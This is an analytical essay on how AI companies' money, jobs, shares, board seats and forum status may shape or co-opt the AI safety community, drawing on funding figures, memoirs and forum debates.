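Holly Elmore runs PauseAI US, which campaigns for a halt to the development of more powerful AI. Transformer reports that she has publicly accused Coefficient of refusing to fund her group "because they serve Anthropic's interests".

Coefficient's general public answer to complaints about gaps in its funding is that other donors should make the bets it doesn't. Its chief executive, Alexander Berger, said in July 2026 that there was a lot of room for other organisations and approaches, according to KSL's *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall*. With this answer, Coefficient concedes that there are gaps but doesn't address the motive Elmore alleges.

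Her suspicion has some basis. Dustin Moskovitz was an early investor in Anthropic, and Coefficient's co-founder now works there. But a spokesperson has said that Moskovitz and Cari Tuna moved their Anthropic stake into a nonprofit in 2025 so that they wouldn't personally profit from it. That removes the simplest motive, but the friendships remain.

The foundation has also turned down plenty of work that no AI company would mind. The critic who complained about hints said it avoided right-of-centre policy groups and research on whether AI systems can feel, and he blamed its fear of embarrassment rather than its ties to Anthropic. He thought grantees could criticise OpenAI safely and Anthropic at only slight risk. Another critic of its policy work tried to give the foundation's side, guessing it would say that the people who wanted to warn politicians were too inexperienced and might do harm.

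Some funding gaps have more ordinary causes. *It looks like there are some good funding opportunities in AI safety right now*, a forum post from late 2024, points out that foundations can't pay for political campaigns and that many think tanks outside America don't want to seem under American influence.

The foundation would probably consider a group that organises street protests against AI companies too disreputable to fund, even if Moskovitz had no connection to Anthropic. Fear of embarrassment therefore explains more of the pattern than a wish to protect Anthropic does. The motive affects how much blame the foundation deserves, but it makes little difference to PauseAI US, which receives no money in either case.

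### Anthropic's shares

The next large source of money is Anthropic. The company began trading on the Nasdaq on 19 November 2026, after selling 980 million shares at $83 each. According to *'Voluntary, revocable'* (Canelakes, 2026), the sale raised a record $81.3 billion and valued the company at about $1.5 trillion. All seven founders have promised to give away 80 per cent of their shares. About half of the staff take part in a donation scheme in which Anthropic adds three shares for each one pledged by longer-serving employees, and one for each pledged by newer staff. The company has also put 5 per cent of its shares into its own fund.

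| Source | Approximate value | State in late November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Founders' pledges | $112 billion at $83 a share | Not binding; shares locked for up to a year |
| Staff pledges | $23 billion at $95 a share | Most shares locked until spring 2027 |
| Company match for staff pledges | $53 billion at $95 a share | Depends on the staff pledges |
| Anthropic Public Benefit Fund | $74 billion at $87.64 a share | No timetable for grants |

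Very little of this money has reached a charity. Anthropic's filing calls the founders' pledges "voluntary, revocable expressions" of intent, and Takvim's *Yüzde 10 bağış sözüyle başlayan hareketin üyeleri milyarder oldu* (2026), a Turkish newspaper report of 29 November, says the founders had not yet distributed any of the pledged money. Some employees have had cash for longer, because in February the company let current and former staff sell up to $6 billion of shares. But many employees will probably give through donor-advised funds, accounts that let a donor give shares away now and choose the charities later, with no legal deadline for choosing.

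Anthropic's own gifts have so far gone mostly to causes other than AI safety. The San Francisco Foundation (2026) announced $50 million for local nonprofits, and the first $500,000 went to a food bank, a winter shelter, a firefighters' toy programme and a charity called GLIDE. Anthropic has also committed $200 million to work on AI's effects on jobs and $150 million to a fellowship that places young workers in nonprofits. The gift closest to AI safety is $40 million in 2026 to Public First Action, which campaigns for AI safeguards. Canelakes classes that gift as policy spending rather than charity.

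Anthropic's founders would give away most of their fortunes under the pledges but keep their control of the company. They jointly hold a special share that carries 50.1 per cent of the votes. World Journal's *Anthropic上市 7名創辦人80%股權捐做慈善* explains that a founder who holds only 2 per cent of the ordinary shares he or she had at the listing still has a say in how to cast those votes. The donated money might therefore support critics of a company that the donors still help run.

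Paying in shares also ties a nonprofit's income to the share price. *Anthropic's founders' 80% giving pledge could be worth nearly $80 billion* (Sataua, 2026) valued the founders' promise in October, before the shares were trading, at about two-thirds of what it was worth a month later. In the first three days of trading, the other three sources in the table together lost about $12 billion. A nonprofit that expects to depend on this money will be poorer if a law, a scandal or its own research brings the share price down, and its director will know this without being told.

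Some people in the movement are already preparing for donations that haven't been made. Jeff Kaufman, who runs a pandemic-detection project, argued in December 2025 that if a lot of money is coming in 2026, a donation is worth more before it arrives, and he said he would adjust his own giving accordingly. A programme associate at Coefficient advised organisations to prepare for closer press attention. The money might never arrive, but Kaufman doesn't expect a repeat of FTX, because nobody could claw back gifts of honestly earned shares even if the whole industry crashed.

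### Who is likely to get it

Transformer expects the money to favour groups that test models, do alignment research or draft practical rules, because their work helps Anthropic look responsible. It expects little to go to PauseAI or Yudkowsky's institute, MIRI, or to groups that want less regulation and faster development. If that is right, the money will support a middle position that most Anthropic employees sincerely hold, rather than whatever would make the company richest.

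Donations from Anthropic's employees are awkward for a group that judges the company. Anthropic's responsible scaling policy, its published rules on safeguards, recommends review by independent bodies with no financial interest in the company. Holden Karnofsky, who led the latest version of the policy, has acknowledged that Anthropic's employees could become "a major source of donations" for the kind of nonprofit that might do these reviews. METR refuses such donations, but other groups have no published policy on them.

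In 2026 the community member who proposed the capacity test also made three predictions about all this, to be checked within five years. If money from Anthropic's shares is capturing the field, he or she expects that:

1. this money will come to provide more than 40 per cent of the funding of AI safety nonprofits;
2. organisations that have recommended binding limits on advanced AI will grow more slowly than the field's funding as a whole;
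3. METR's budget will grow more slowly than those of evaluation groups aligned with Anthropic, unless METR finds substantial money from governments or others outside the industry.

Anthropic's donors could easily come to provide 40 per cent of the field's funding. Other funders expect to give about $1.85 billion in 2026, according to figures that Manifund collected, so Anthropic's donors would have to add about $1.2 billion a year. At the share price of 23 November, the staff pledges and the company's match are worth about $70 billion. Less than 2 per cent of that each year would be enough, even if the founders gave nothing. However, it is unclear whether the field could spend the money well, and many employees may prefer to fund malaria nets or animal welfare.

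There is no sign yet of the predicted 40 per cent, which is unsurprising while most of the shares are locked. Whether the prediction comes true will also depend on which donations count as Anthropic money. Moskovitz and Jaan Tallinn, who already fund most of the field's philanthropy, were early investors in Anthropic but made their fortunes elsewhere. If everything they give were counted, the prediction would already be true, but it would be of little use.

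The evidence on the second prediction is mixed. Elmore's complaint fits it. But Moskovitz and Tallinn, both early investors in Anthropic, also fund the new Lightcone Commons. One of the evaluators who help choose its grants is Yudkowsky, who would shut Anthropic down and wants a worldwide halt to the development of more powerful AI. This is hard to reconcile with simple capture, although the new fund is much smaller than Coefficient. A proper test would group organisations by what they have recommended and compare their budgets over several years, but the funders' totals don't allow that comparison.

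The third prediction is poorly designed. METR turns down donations that its rivals may accept, so it could grow more slowly because of its own rules, even if Anthropic's employees wanted to fund it. Slow growth would still leave the field with a relatively weaker independent evaluator, but it wouldn't show that donors had punished METR for its findings.

The author also said the worry would be proved wrong if sources outside the industry provided more than half of all AI safety funding and organisations produced findings that led to binding limits on Anthropic. These conditions can overlap with the predictions. If Anthropic's donors provided 42 per cent of the funding and outsiders provided 55, the first prediction would be right, but half of the refutation would also be met. Still, the funding shares are worth tracking, because few claims in this argument come with numbers that could prove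 their author wrong.

### What the donors believed before they were rich

The best defence of these donors is that their commitments predate Anthropic. Dario Amodei joined Giving What We Can as a student in 2010, eleven years before Anthropic was founded. He was its 43rd member, and members promise at least a tenth of their income to effective charities. Jared Kaplan, another Anthropic founder, recalls driving to an event with Amodei when both were doctoral students and discussing which charities could do the most good. Takvim counts at least 50 current and former Anthropic employees who have made the same promise. Coefficient was also funding AI safety before Anthropic existed.

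On this view, these donors worried about AI first, founded or joined a company because of that worry, and became rich as a side effect. They are now funding what they would always have funded if they'd had the money, so critics have the causes backwards. Leif Wenar, a Stanford philosopher and severe critic of effective altruism, told Transformer that he mostly trusts them to keep their pledges. He would be glad to see them spend the money on improving their own industry, which they understand better than they understand poverty.

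I find no good reason to doubt their sincerity, and the defence succeeds against the charge that Anthropic's shares bought its employees' interest in AI safety.

A promise in 2010 to give a tenth of one's income to charity implies no position on whether a company should build advanced AI, or who should be allowed to stop it. Those opinions formed later, among colleagues who had a financial stake in the answers. An early pledge doesn't guarantee good conduct either, since Bankman-Fried was the 1,888th person to make that promise. Opinions inside Anthropic vary. Jacob Coxon, who made the same promise, left the company in 2026 and warned that superintelligent AI could escape human control.

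The defence also does not account for selection. In 2021, some people who feared AI thought a careful company should build it, and others thought nobody should. Both groups were sincere, and neither could know who was right. Some of the first group joined Anthropic and now have billions of dollars to give to organisations that share their view, while most of the second group stayed away and so have no shares to give.

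## Jobs, shares and board seats

A funder can shape a debate by choosing which critics to fund, and an AI company can shape it by hiring critics, even if nobody at the company intends to harm the opposition. Many of these critics join because they think they can make the company's models safer. But once they join, their shares, contracts and friendships at work give them reasons to keep criticism to themselves.

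### From the fellowship to the company

MATS, a research fellowship, is one of the most prestigious routes into AI safety. It pairs newcomers with experienced researchers for twelve weeks in Berkeley, London or remotely. According to *Apply to MATS Summer 2026*, fellows receive a $15,000 stipend, $12,000 for computing, and free housing and meals. Some mentors work at Anthropic, Google DeepMind or OpenAI, and others at nonprofits or the British government's AI Security Institute. A fellow may therefore spend the summer working with someone who can later recommend her for a job at an AI company.

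MATS trained 446 fellows in four years and says that about 80 per cent of its alumni now work directly on AI safety or security, whether at companies or nonprofits. An independent count bears a little more directly on critics' concerns. It covered the profiles of 647 people from nine fellowships, 218 of them from MATS, and estimated that about 30, or 4.5 per cent, worked at leading AI companies outside the safety teams. It left out people on the safety teams, where most fellows presumably hope to work, so the companies' full share is probably a good deal higher. The count was also done quickly, partly with AI tools, and came with a warning not to treat the results as conclusive.

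A few MATS fellows end up building the models. *MATS Alumni Impact Analysis* reports an older survey in which three people who had finished the programme before the winter of 2023–24 said they were working on AI capabilities, meaning they were making AI more powerful. Two of them were at Anthropic working on pretraining, the stage in which a model learns from an enormous amount of text, and one described the job as "alignment and pretraining". Three people are too few to establish a trend, but that job description suggests how easily alignment work can turn into capabilities work.

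Many people who want to work on AI safety take advice from 80,000 Hours, a charity that helps people find careers that do a lot of good. In July 2026 its job board stopped listing mid-career and senior jobs in global health, animal welfare and climate change. 80,000 Hours' *Why we’re increasing the AI focus of our job board* (2026) attributes the decision to faster AI progress than its author had expected. AI jobs now make up a larger share of the listings for experienced professionals, though not all of them are at AI companies.

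80,000 Hours' *Should you work at a frontier AI company?* (2023, substantially updated in 2024) answers that "it's complicated". It recommends some jobs in safety research, policy and information security, and says a few of them may be among the most useful jobs anywhere. It says most other jobs, from training bigger models to sales and fundraising, mainly speed up AI, and it advises readers to avoid them unless they trust the company's leaders a great deal. The charity has also heard of companies encouraging people who applied for safety jobs to try for other roles instead.

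Critics think this advice is too friendly. *Why I think it's net harmful to do technical safety research*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, criticizes the charity for picking out jobs at OpenAI and Anthropic, some of them in lobbying or engineering support, without warning applicants about the companies' past behaviour. In 2024 another forum member asked it to drop OpenAI altogether. The head of the job board agreed that OpenAI had been manipulative, but kept listing its security and safety jobs because a listing isn't an endorsement. The policy is reasonable, but a student who finds OpenAI on a charity's hand-picked list could easily mistake the listing for an endorsement.

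The charity also has a conflict of interest, which it discloses in a footnote. Its largest funder is Coefficient Giving, whose co-founder, Holden Karnofsky, is married to Anthropic's president. She owns shares in both Anthropic and OpenAI.

### Shares, friends and secrets

Employees of AI companies usually receive part of their pay in shares, which become theirs in instalments over several years. 80,000 Hours reports that this arrangement, commonly called "golden handcuffs", leads some people to stay longer than they think they should.

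Shares also create a conflict of interest. Suppose a researcher who tests new models owns $3 million of her employer's shares and finds a fault that would delay a release by six months. If the delay would cut the share price by 10 per cent, reporting the fault would cost her $300,000. She may well report it anyway, but the money gives her a reason to rerun the test in the hope of a different result, and she may think she is only being careful.

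Friendships at work also influence people, but more slowly. 80,000 Hours warns that people's opinions tend to drift towards those of their colleagues, and advises readers who join an AI company to keep friends whose income doesn't depend on it. It thinks most managers at these companies are honest about why they believe in the work. But a company mostly hires and keeps people who believe in it, so a newcomer who asks colleagues for their views will hear a biased sample of opinion.

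Confidentiality is harder to object to, since any company has secrets to keep from competitors. But outsiders can't tell whether an employee is silent because nothing is wrong or because she isn't allowed to discuss a problem.

Until May 2024, according to 80,000 Hours, departing OpenAI employees stood to lose their shares if they refused to sign non-disparagement agreements. These barred them from criticising the company or acknowledging that the agreements existed. Daniel Kokotajlo, a policy researcher, refused to sign when he left that spring, though he expected it to cost him most of his family's wealth. OpenAI dropped the practice after a public outcry. Anthropic had included similar clauses in some severance agreements, and in 2024 it said that it would stop using them and that people who had signed were free to speak.

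The secrecy did more damage than the ban on criticism. If the public had known about the agreements, it could have discounted the silence of former staff. Instead, someone who noticed in 2022 that few of them criticized OpenAI might reasonably have concluded that they had little to complain about.

### Richard Ngo on flinching

People who still worked at OpenAI rarely criticised it, even mildly, and no contract explains why. In August 2026 Richard Ngo, who had worked at DeepMind and then OpenAI, offered an explanation in *What just happened?*, using himself as one of the examples.

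He thinks many people in AI safety badly want to do something that feels important, and that the biggest opportunities to do so come with money, prestige and closeness to power. He admits that this was a large part of why he joined OpenAI. Once inside, he says, people "flinch" from criticising or contradicting powerful people, and even from feeling cynical about them. They then find respectable arguments for whatever their bosses want to do, usually without lying.

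Ngo's main example is an argument he heard from Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, in 2022 or 2023. Altman said that faster progress in algorithms would make AI safer. If algorithms improved slowly while the world kept making chips, a new method could exploit a large stock of computing power all at once, and AI would improve dangerously fast. Researchers call this an overhang. Ngo accepted the argument until he heard that Altman planned to raise enormous sums for new chip factories, which would add to that stock. He was shocked, and concluded that he had been avoiding the thought that Altman might not mean what he said.

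Ngo also noticed the flinch in his own voting. He reread an old forum post by Adam Shimi, one of the few early posts to discuss the AI companies critically, and found he had strongly downvoted it. He thinks he did so because he feared the community would alienate OpenAI. A strong downvote makes a post less visible, so his vote also affected what other people read.

Ngo is hardest on Paul Christiano, who led alignment research at OpenAI until 2021. Ngo could find no public criticism of the company from those years, only an endorsement of its safety team. So Christiano's reputation helped OpenAI, even though, as Ngo understands it, he privately opposed the push to build much larger language models. Ngo doesn't think it unusual to avoid criticising an employer in public, but he objects to it when people trust the employer partly because they expect the employee to speak up. He says that he and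 most of his colleagues did no better.

Ngo's memoir reconstructs motives from years ago. He wrote it after turning against the companies, and converts tend to be harsh about their former beliefs. Some of his colleagues may have said nothing because they agreed with OpenAI's plans. But he gains little by admitting that he was sycophantic, and the downvote is something he did at the time rather than a feeling he remembers. His account is decent evidence that he flinched and a reasonable guess about the others.

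*Did the alignment community underestimate its power* lists "Trusting Anthropic too much" among the mistakes the community is now likely to repeat, and compares it with the earlier trust in OpenAI.

### Joe Carlsmith goes to Anthropic

Joe Carlsmith is a useful test of that warning, because few people have acknowledged the risks of joining an AI company so publicly and still joined one. He is a philosopher who spent about seven years at Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving) and wrote some of the best-known work on whether AI systems might seek power. In November 2025 he left to help Anthropic design the document that sets out the character and values of Claude, its AI model.

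His two main reasons were that he thought this work suited him unusually well and would matter more as the models became more capable, and that, after years of writing about AI companies from a distance, he wanted to see how they worked. He also thought Anthropic did more good than harm, though he was less sure of this than he would have liked.

He then set out the case against himself. He put the chance that technology like Anthropic's destroys humanity's future at 10% or more, and said Anthropic might well be the company that does it. He thought a wiser world would not let any company build superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, with today's knowledge. He conceded that Anthropic was already taking a large share of the field's talent, which could make people think alike and discourage them from criticising the company, and that he was adding to the problem. Under his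 agreement with Anthropic, the company had to approve what he wrote about his work there, but he could publish anything else as long as he made clear that he spoke for himself. He said he would see being unable to do the public writing he wanted as a strong reason to leave.

Forum members objected more to Carlsmith's shares than to his job. One said that a person who helps judge whether a model is safe should at least not stand to lose a fortune if it isn't. Carlsmith agreed that the conflict was real, and added that it was worse for Anthropic's leaders, who have more shares and more influence. But he said the sum was large enough "that I don't turn it down casually". He wanted to be able to donate some of it, and also mentioned his family, perhaps having children, and the freedom to fund his own projects. He decided to accept the shares for now and to reconsider if his role changed.

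Another Anthropic employee defended keeping shares, saying they never came to mind when the employee argued inside the company for something that would cost it money. A critic replied that people often don't notice what sways them. The employee accepted this but thought that friends, a secure and prestigious job and the pleasure of being in the know were all much stronger influences. That is probably true of many employees, but it is a poor defence of keeping the shares because, as another member pointed out, an employee could refuse them and also plan how to resist the influence of colleagues.

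Owning shares may make an employee more convincing when she asks colleagues to accept a costly delay, because she will lose money too. It makes her less convincing outside the company, where many people already suspect that AI companies talk about extinction to advertise how powerful their products are. Pledging the shares to charity reduces the conflict of interest but doesn't remove it, because someone who hopes to buy malaria nets with them still wants the price to stay high.

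Carlsmith has so far kept most of his freedom to oppose Anthropic in general terms, and his warnings are stronger than those of many people outside AI companies. But Anthropic controls what he may publish about his own work, the subject he will know best, and his shares give him a reason to judge that work kindly. He could have removed that reason by asking for a salary without shares, as some of his critics wanted.

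### Two seats at OpenAI

A board seat should be the best position an outsider can have, because directors can give orders to a company's managers. People from the safety community have twice taken seats on OpenAI's board, and both cases show how useful a seat is and what its drawbacks are.

In 2017 Open Philanthropy agreed to give OpenAI $30 million over three years, and Karnofsky, who then ran the foundation, joined OpenAI's board. OpenAI was still a pure nonprofit, so its directors had the final say over everything it did. Karnofsky had one vote and shared responsibility for overseeing its work on safety and governance. Open Philanthropy said it expected most of the benefit to come from this partnership rather than from what the money funded.

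The foundation also lent OpenAI its reputation. The blogger Ben Hoffman argued at the time that this mattered more to OpenAI than the money. He reasoned that OpenAI hardly needed another $30 million when its backers had promised it a billion, so it must have wanted something else from a funder known for worrying about AI. Few people took up the subject. Ngo recalls very little criticism of the AI companies on the forums before ChatGPT came out in late 2022, and cites the comments on one of Hoffman's posts to show how much the community disliked such criticism.

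During Karnofsky's years on the board, OpenAI created a for-profit arm, took $1 billion from Microsoft and built GPT-3. Little is public about what he argued for in meetings, so he may have prevented worse decisions or agreed with all of these. He left in 2021, the year his wife and others founded Anthropic. Helen Toner, who had once worked at Open Philanthropy, joined the board that year.

In November 2023 Toner and three other directors fired Altman, whom they accused of dishonesty. Most of the employees threatened to follow him to Microsoft, and within days he was back and most of the directors who had fired him were gone. A co-opted board would not have fired him. The directors had the legal power to do it, but OpenAI was worth very little without its staff, who wanted him back.

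Christiano took the other seat in September 2026. The OpenAI Foundation appointed him to its own board and to its Safety and Security Committee, which oversees safety across all of OpenAI. The foundation owns about 26 per cent of the company but can appoint and remove all the company's directors. Christiano is a non-voting observer on the company's board.

Under OpenAI's agreement with California's attorney general, the committee can halt the release of a model even if OpenAI's own risk rules would allow it. A forum member who had never heard of this power was encouraged, but pointed out that most of the danger may come from training a model and using it inside the company. The foundation is also less independent than it sounds. When Christiano joined, nine people, including Altman, sat on the boards of both the foundation and the company, so most of the directors who are supposed to supervise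 the company were also directors of it.

Christiano remains a senior adviser at the US government's AI standards centre, where he had worked on testing advanced models, but because of his board seat he now takes no part in anything to do with OpenAI or in testing any company's models. The government has therefore lost one of its best-qualified judges of AI models for as long as he holds both jobs. Readers of his public statement took a note he added to mean that he had softened his tone because he was now a director.

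Christiano still warned in the statement that neither OpenAI nor the rest of the industry was on track to reduce the danger to an acceptable level. He put the risk of a catastrophic loss of control at 4 per cent within a year and 15 per cent within three. He said he was neither endorsing nor criticising OpenAI's safety practices by joining, and asked people to judge the company by behaviour that outsiders can verify.

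The forums reacted at once, unlike in 2017. Ngo said ties to OpenAI had made safety researchers, including Christiano and himself, behave in "low-integrity ways". He resigned from Constellation, a Berkeley research centre, because he thought Christiano had in effect promised not to speak honestly about AI companies. He thinks Christiano has influenced the centre's strategy more than anyone else has. Others were more sympathetic. One suggested that some thoughtful people should give up their public voice to influence powerful institutions from inside, while others stay independent, and another asked why anyone should have to choose.

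One member who disapproved of technical jobs at OpenAI called the board seat defensible and trusted Christiano to resign publicly if necessary. Then someone asked whether Christiano had signed OpenAI's non-disparagement agreement when he left in 2021. He had signed the standard one and had never mentioned it in public. He said he held no OpenAI shares now and had held none when he joined the government, and he disagreed with parts of the critics' interpretation of the agreement. The member found his explanation fairly reasonable, but the episode weakens the case for relying on him to speak out, because he had five years to disclose that he had signed, including more than two after OpenAI gave up the practice.

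It is too early to tell whether the committee will ever stop something that OpenAI's managers want to release. If it never does, his seat will look like Selznick's formal co-optation, in which outsiders get a title but no power. If it does, and OpenAI obeys, the community will have gained more from the seat than it lost by his silence.

### Whether someone worse would take the place

People who take these jobs and seats often say that if they refused, someone worse would take their place. The argument depends on four claims:

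1. The company will fill the position whoever refuses it.
2. The person it finds instead will do more harm or less good.
3. Whoever holds the position can make the company safer.
4. Accepting it costs the people who stay outside little.

OpenAI would probably have found another director if Christiano had refused. The claim that the company will fill the position anyway is weaker for researchers and engineers. 80,000 Hours takes the companies' high salaries and fast hiring as signs that they are short of talent. If so, one more good applicant means more work gets done.

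Ngo objects that the "someone else" may be making the same argument. He guesses that the team behind ChatGPT thought another company would launch a similar product if OpenAI didn't. But the most likely rivals also employed researchers who cared about safety, and those researchers also told themselves that someone else would do it anyway. If all of them had refused, they might have slowed everything down. Ngo therefore advises people to decide as though they were choosing for many others in a similar position.

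Carlsmith's partial reply is that some companies would race ahead whatever anyone else did, so Anthropic can't restrain them by restraining itself. How much this matters depends on who the competitors are. Refusing together might have worked when only a few companies were building large language models and people worried about AI held senior jobs at most of them. There are now many more competitors, and some of them don't share the community's fears at all, so one person's refusal is less likely to be part of a general refusal.

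Whether the replacement would be worse depends on the job. A safety team that hires its second choice will probably do less for safety. But when the job is to make models more capable, a talented and conscientious person may do more harm than a mediocre one who never thinks about the risks. 80,000 Hours similarly argues that a job offer is evidence that the applicant would do the work better than the next candidate, which is bad if the work is harmful.

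OpenAI's superalignment team is the usual evidence against the claim that insiders can make a company safer. The team worked on how to control AI more capable than people, and OpenAI had publicly promised it 20 per cent of the company's computing power. Several senior members left in the spring of 2024 complaining of a lack of support, and the team had reportedly not received the promised computing power. OpenAI then dissolved the team. Employees can still have great power over an AI company when they are willing to leave together, but OpenAI's employees had used that power a few months earlier to defend their chief executive, Altman, forcing the board to take him back within days.

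Less dramatic pressure sometimes works too. 80,000 Hours' *What should you do next?* reports that OpenAI employees recently complained, publicly and privately, about the company's political activities and got clarifications and commitments.

The least examined claim is that outsiders lose little when someone accepts an offer. When a company hires an independent critic, outsiders lose her as a critic, even if she does excellent work there. Carlsmith knowingly accepted this loss. Refusing also has drawbacks, which fall on the person who refuses. In a reply to *What just happened?*, a researcher at a small group called ACS said that in early 2023 he and his colleagues had thought of several ways to make language models more capable. They published none of them, got no credit for holding back, and had trouble keeping staff and raising money. Another researcher answered that he could probably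 earn ten times as much by working on capabilities but would rather not die. That choice is admirable, but a community that needs everyone to make it will be short of people.

Even if all four claims are true, taking the job could still be wrong. 80,000 Hours thinks common-sense morality gives people a strong reason not to do harmful work, even if someone else would do it. Carlsmith thinks some people he knows are right to work at institutions that do more harm than good, so long as their own work helps. On either view, the argument is most convincing for a seat on a safety committee or a job protecting a model from thieves. It is least convincing for a job training the next, larger model, where companies have the most to gain if good people accept it.

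### The people who left

A fair number of the critics who took jobs at AI companies have left still critical, which suggests that hiring does not simply absorb them. Seven people left OpenAI in 2021 to found Anthropic, partly over safety, and members of the superalignment team left in 2024. Kokotajlo founded the AI Futures Project, a nonprofit that forecasts AI progress, and co-wrote *AI 2027*, a widely read scenario of how AI could escape control. Jade Leung, who had led OpenAI's governance work, became chief technology officer of Britain's AI Security Institute.

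Geoffrey Irving, who had worked on language models at OpenAI and DeepMind, also joined that institute. He still thought safety research inside companies was often worth the risk of speeding up AI, but he found the arguments for it "uneasy to live in day to day". 80,000 Hours now cites examples such as Leung and Kokotajlo when it urges company employees to use their influence before it disappears.

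Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in September 2026 with a warning that AI could kill everyone, and reportedly left before his shares had vested. Weeks earlier, Ngo had complained that no Anthropic employee had publicly resigned over the company's decision to compete at the frontier of AI, which many in the community had understood it would avoid. The Wall Street Journal covered Coxon's resignation, and one forum member thought the coverage made it more useful than taking the same stand only in front of colleagues. Another advised anyone thinking of following him to find a journalist first, because an unplanned resignation would probably not get such an article.

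These people are strong evidence that a job at an AI company doesn't silence critics for good. Some were more effective critics after leaving than before joining, because they knew how the companies worked and journalists listen to former insiders. By the definition used here, the companies either didn't co-opt them or did so only briefly.

But people who leave one company may stay in the industry. The people who left OpenAI to found Anthropic now compete with it, and Jan Leike, who had led OpenAI's superalignment team with Ilya Sutskever, joined them. If a company's most worried employees leave first, those who remain will be less worried on average and will find it easier to agree with one another. Outsiders also can't distinguish an employee who privately agrees with Coxon but stays until she receives her next batch of shares from one who thinks he is wrong.

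## Status and attention, and who gets heard

Kokotajlo and Coxon reached a wide audience when they left their companies, partly because journalists listen to former insiders. Most people in AI safety lack that advantage. Whether colleagues read their work depends largely on the forums, which rank posts by votes, and on informal status, which goes to whoever has the best models to study. An AI company can benefit from both the voting and the status without paying or threatening anyone.

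### How votes become attention

A LessWrong reader can give a post a normal vote with one click, or a strong vote by holding the button down. According to LessWrong's *Vote Strength*, a normal vote is worth one point, or two once the voter has 1,000 karma. Strong votes vary much more:

| Voter's karma | Points per strong vote |
|---|---|
| 0 | 1 |
| 100 | 3 |
| 1,000 | 6 |
| 10,000 | 9 |
| 100,000 | 13 |
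| 500,000 | 16 |

EA Forum's *Vote strength* gives the same figures for that site. The scale flattens as karma rises, so going from 1,000 to 10,000 karma adds only three points to a strong vote. Even so, one strong downvote from someone with 10,000 karma cancels the upvotes of nine newcomers.

LessWrong's front page favours posts that are both new and popular, so early votes matter most. The site's software, ForumMagnum, is public, and anyone can look up how it ranks posts. The example below divides a post's karma by (age in hours + 2)^1.5, which is a generic formula of the kind many news sites use, not LessWrong's own.

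Suppose three regulars with 10,000 karma each strongly upvote post A soon after it appears, while ten newcomers each give post B a normal upvote. Two hours later, the two posts are competing with two older ones:

| Post | Age | Karma | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 hours | 27 | 3.38 |
| C | 10 hours | 100 | 2.41 |
| D | 22 hours | 200 | 1.70 |
| B | 2 hours | 10 | 1.25 |

Post A ranks first and post B ranks last, although more than three times as many people liked B. If each person's vote had counted for one point, A would have scored 0.38 and B would have been well ahead.

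A's lead then grows. Suppose 400 people open A over the next eight hours because it is at the top, and 100 open B. If one in twenty readers of each post gives it a point, A gains 20 points and B gains five. The gap widens from 17 points to 32, even though the later readers liked both posts equally.

Weighted votes have a reasonable purpose. People who have written a lot that others found useful are probably better judges than someone who joined yesterday, and they are less likely to be voting from several accounts. In *Vote power should scale with karma*, a discussion on the Effective Altruism Forum, one user said the weights help keep moderation sustainable and agreed with most decisions to vote a post below zero. Another thought the gap in voting power was too large, and said that a couple of heavy downvotes can bury a reasonable comment on animal welfare.

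*Revisiting the karma system*, a post on the same forum, gives the main argument against the weights, that they let a fairly small number of people decide what everyone else sees and so worsen groupthink. Its author didn't accept the usual answer that the flattened scale solves this problem.

An AI company would find it hard to buy this kind of influence directly, because a new account would need years of popular writing to earn it. But when a company hires a long-standing member, that member keeps their karma and can still vote on posts about the company. Other readers see only a post's total score. One such vote, Ngo's strong downvote of an early post about the AI companies, is known only because he confessed to it.

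LessWrong's moderators also choose some posts by hand, which they call curation, and display them more prominently than if posts were ranked by votes alone. This can bring attention to a good post that few people noticed, but it depends on the taste of a small team.

Newcomers usually have to prove themselves on LessWrong before they can join the AI Alignment Forum. If the regulars undervalue a newcomer's work, that person therefore struggles to gain status on LessWrong and to get into the Forum. The rule probably keeps out a great deal of bad work, and some good work by people who think the regulars are wrong about something basic.

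### What the companies have that others want

The best place to study the most capable models is inside the company that built them. A researcher there may be able to examine a model before the company announces it, see how it was trained, and run experiments that no university could afford. Her results are likely to interest more people because they concern the systems people are worried about.

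The companies also make most of the news. Transformer describes young safety researchers publishing their own work in step with the latest model releases. A field that works to the companies' timetable tends to discuss their most recent releases.

Strauss, Moure and colleagues (2025), in *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research*, tried to measure how much attention company research gets. They collected 9,439 papers on generative AI, mostly on models that produce text, from five companies and six American universities. The papers date from January 2020 to March 2025, and 1,178 of them concern safety and reliability. When authors came from several places, the team divided the credit, so a paper with two OpenAI authors out of four counted as half a paper for OpenAI. These are some of their results for all generative AI research:

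| | Papers | Citations | Citations per paper |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google DeepMind | 969 | 69,453 | 72 |
| OpenAI | 64 | 17,709 | 278 |
| Anthropic | 62 | 8,127 | 131 |
| Stanford | 828 | 19,701 | 24 |
| Carnegie Mellon | 878 | 17,030 | 19 |
| UC Berkeley | 421 | 9,705 | 23 |
| All five companies | 1,527 | 119,845 | 78 |
| All six universities | 3,578 | 78,858 | 22 |

In safety and reliability research alone, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind each had far more citations than any of the six universities, although only DeepMind wrote more safety papers than any of the universities. After adjusting for topic, Strauss and colleagues still found that a company paper had about 4.5 times the odds of a university paper of being among the most cited 1 per cent.

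Citations measure attention, and a paper can attract it without being right. Someone who uses a company's model or training method will usually cite the paper that introduced it, whatever they think of the company, so some of the lead comes from researchers using these tools rather than from deference. The true lead may be larger, because the data seem to omit an OpenAI paper with about 13,000 citations.

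Who gets attention matters because companies and universities study different things. The companies' most cited safety work covers aligning and testing models before release, while research on bias gets noticed mainly when universities do it. A keyword search for topics such as persuasion, addiction and flattery by chatbots found only six company papers and 16 university ones. Strauss and colleagues blame both commercial incentives and the philosophy of existential risk, which they think spread through the companies and then into universities. If they are right about the philosophy's influence, the AI safety community helped set the companies' priorities.

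Interviews can show what researchers think of one another better than citations can. *Studying People to Study AI* (Bo, Aoyagui and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 93 researchers in AI safety and ethics, most of them academics, and interviewed 17. A policy manager at a European nonprofit found it very problematic that everyone assumes "the AI labs have the best scientists, so they know what they're talking about", because the companies have a commercial reason to make their models look robust. An academic said of a conference meant to bring the two fields together that "the safety groups have money and presence". So to some people in AI ethics, the safety community itself looks like the rich and well-connected side.

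These are the impressions of a few people who volunteered to talk. Some of the interviews also suggest that cost helps explain why certain methods prevail. After losing a grant, one researcher abandoned a study of how people interact with AI that would have cost about $300,000. Another estimated that a purely computational paper costs under $1,000. Given that difference, computational work would probably dominate the field even if nobody admired the companies.

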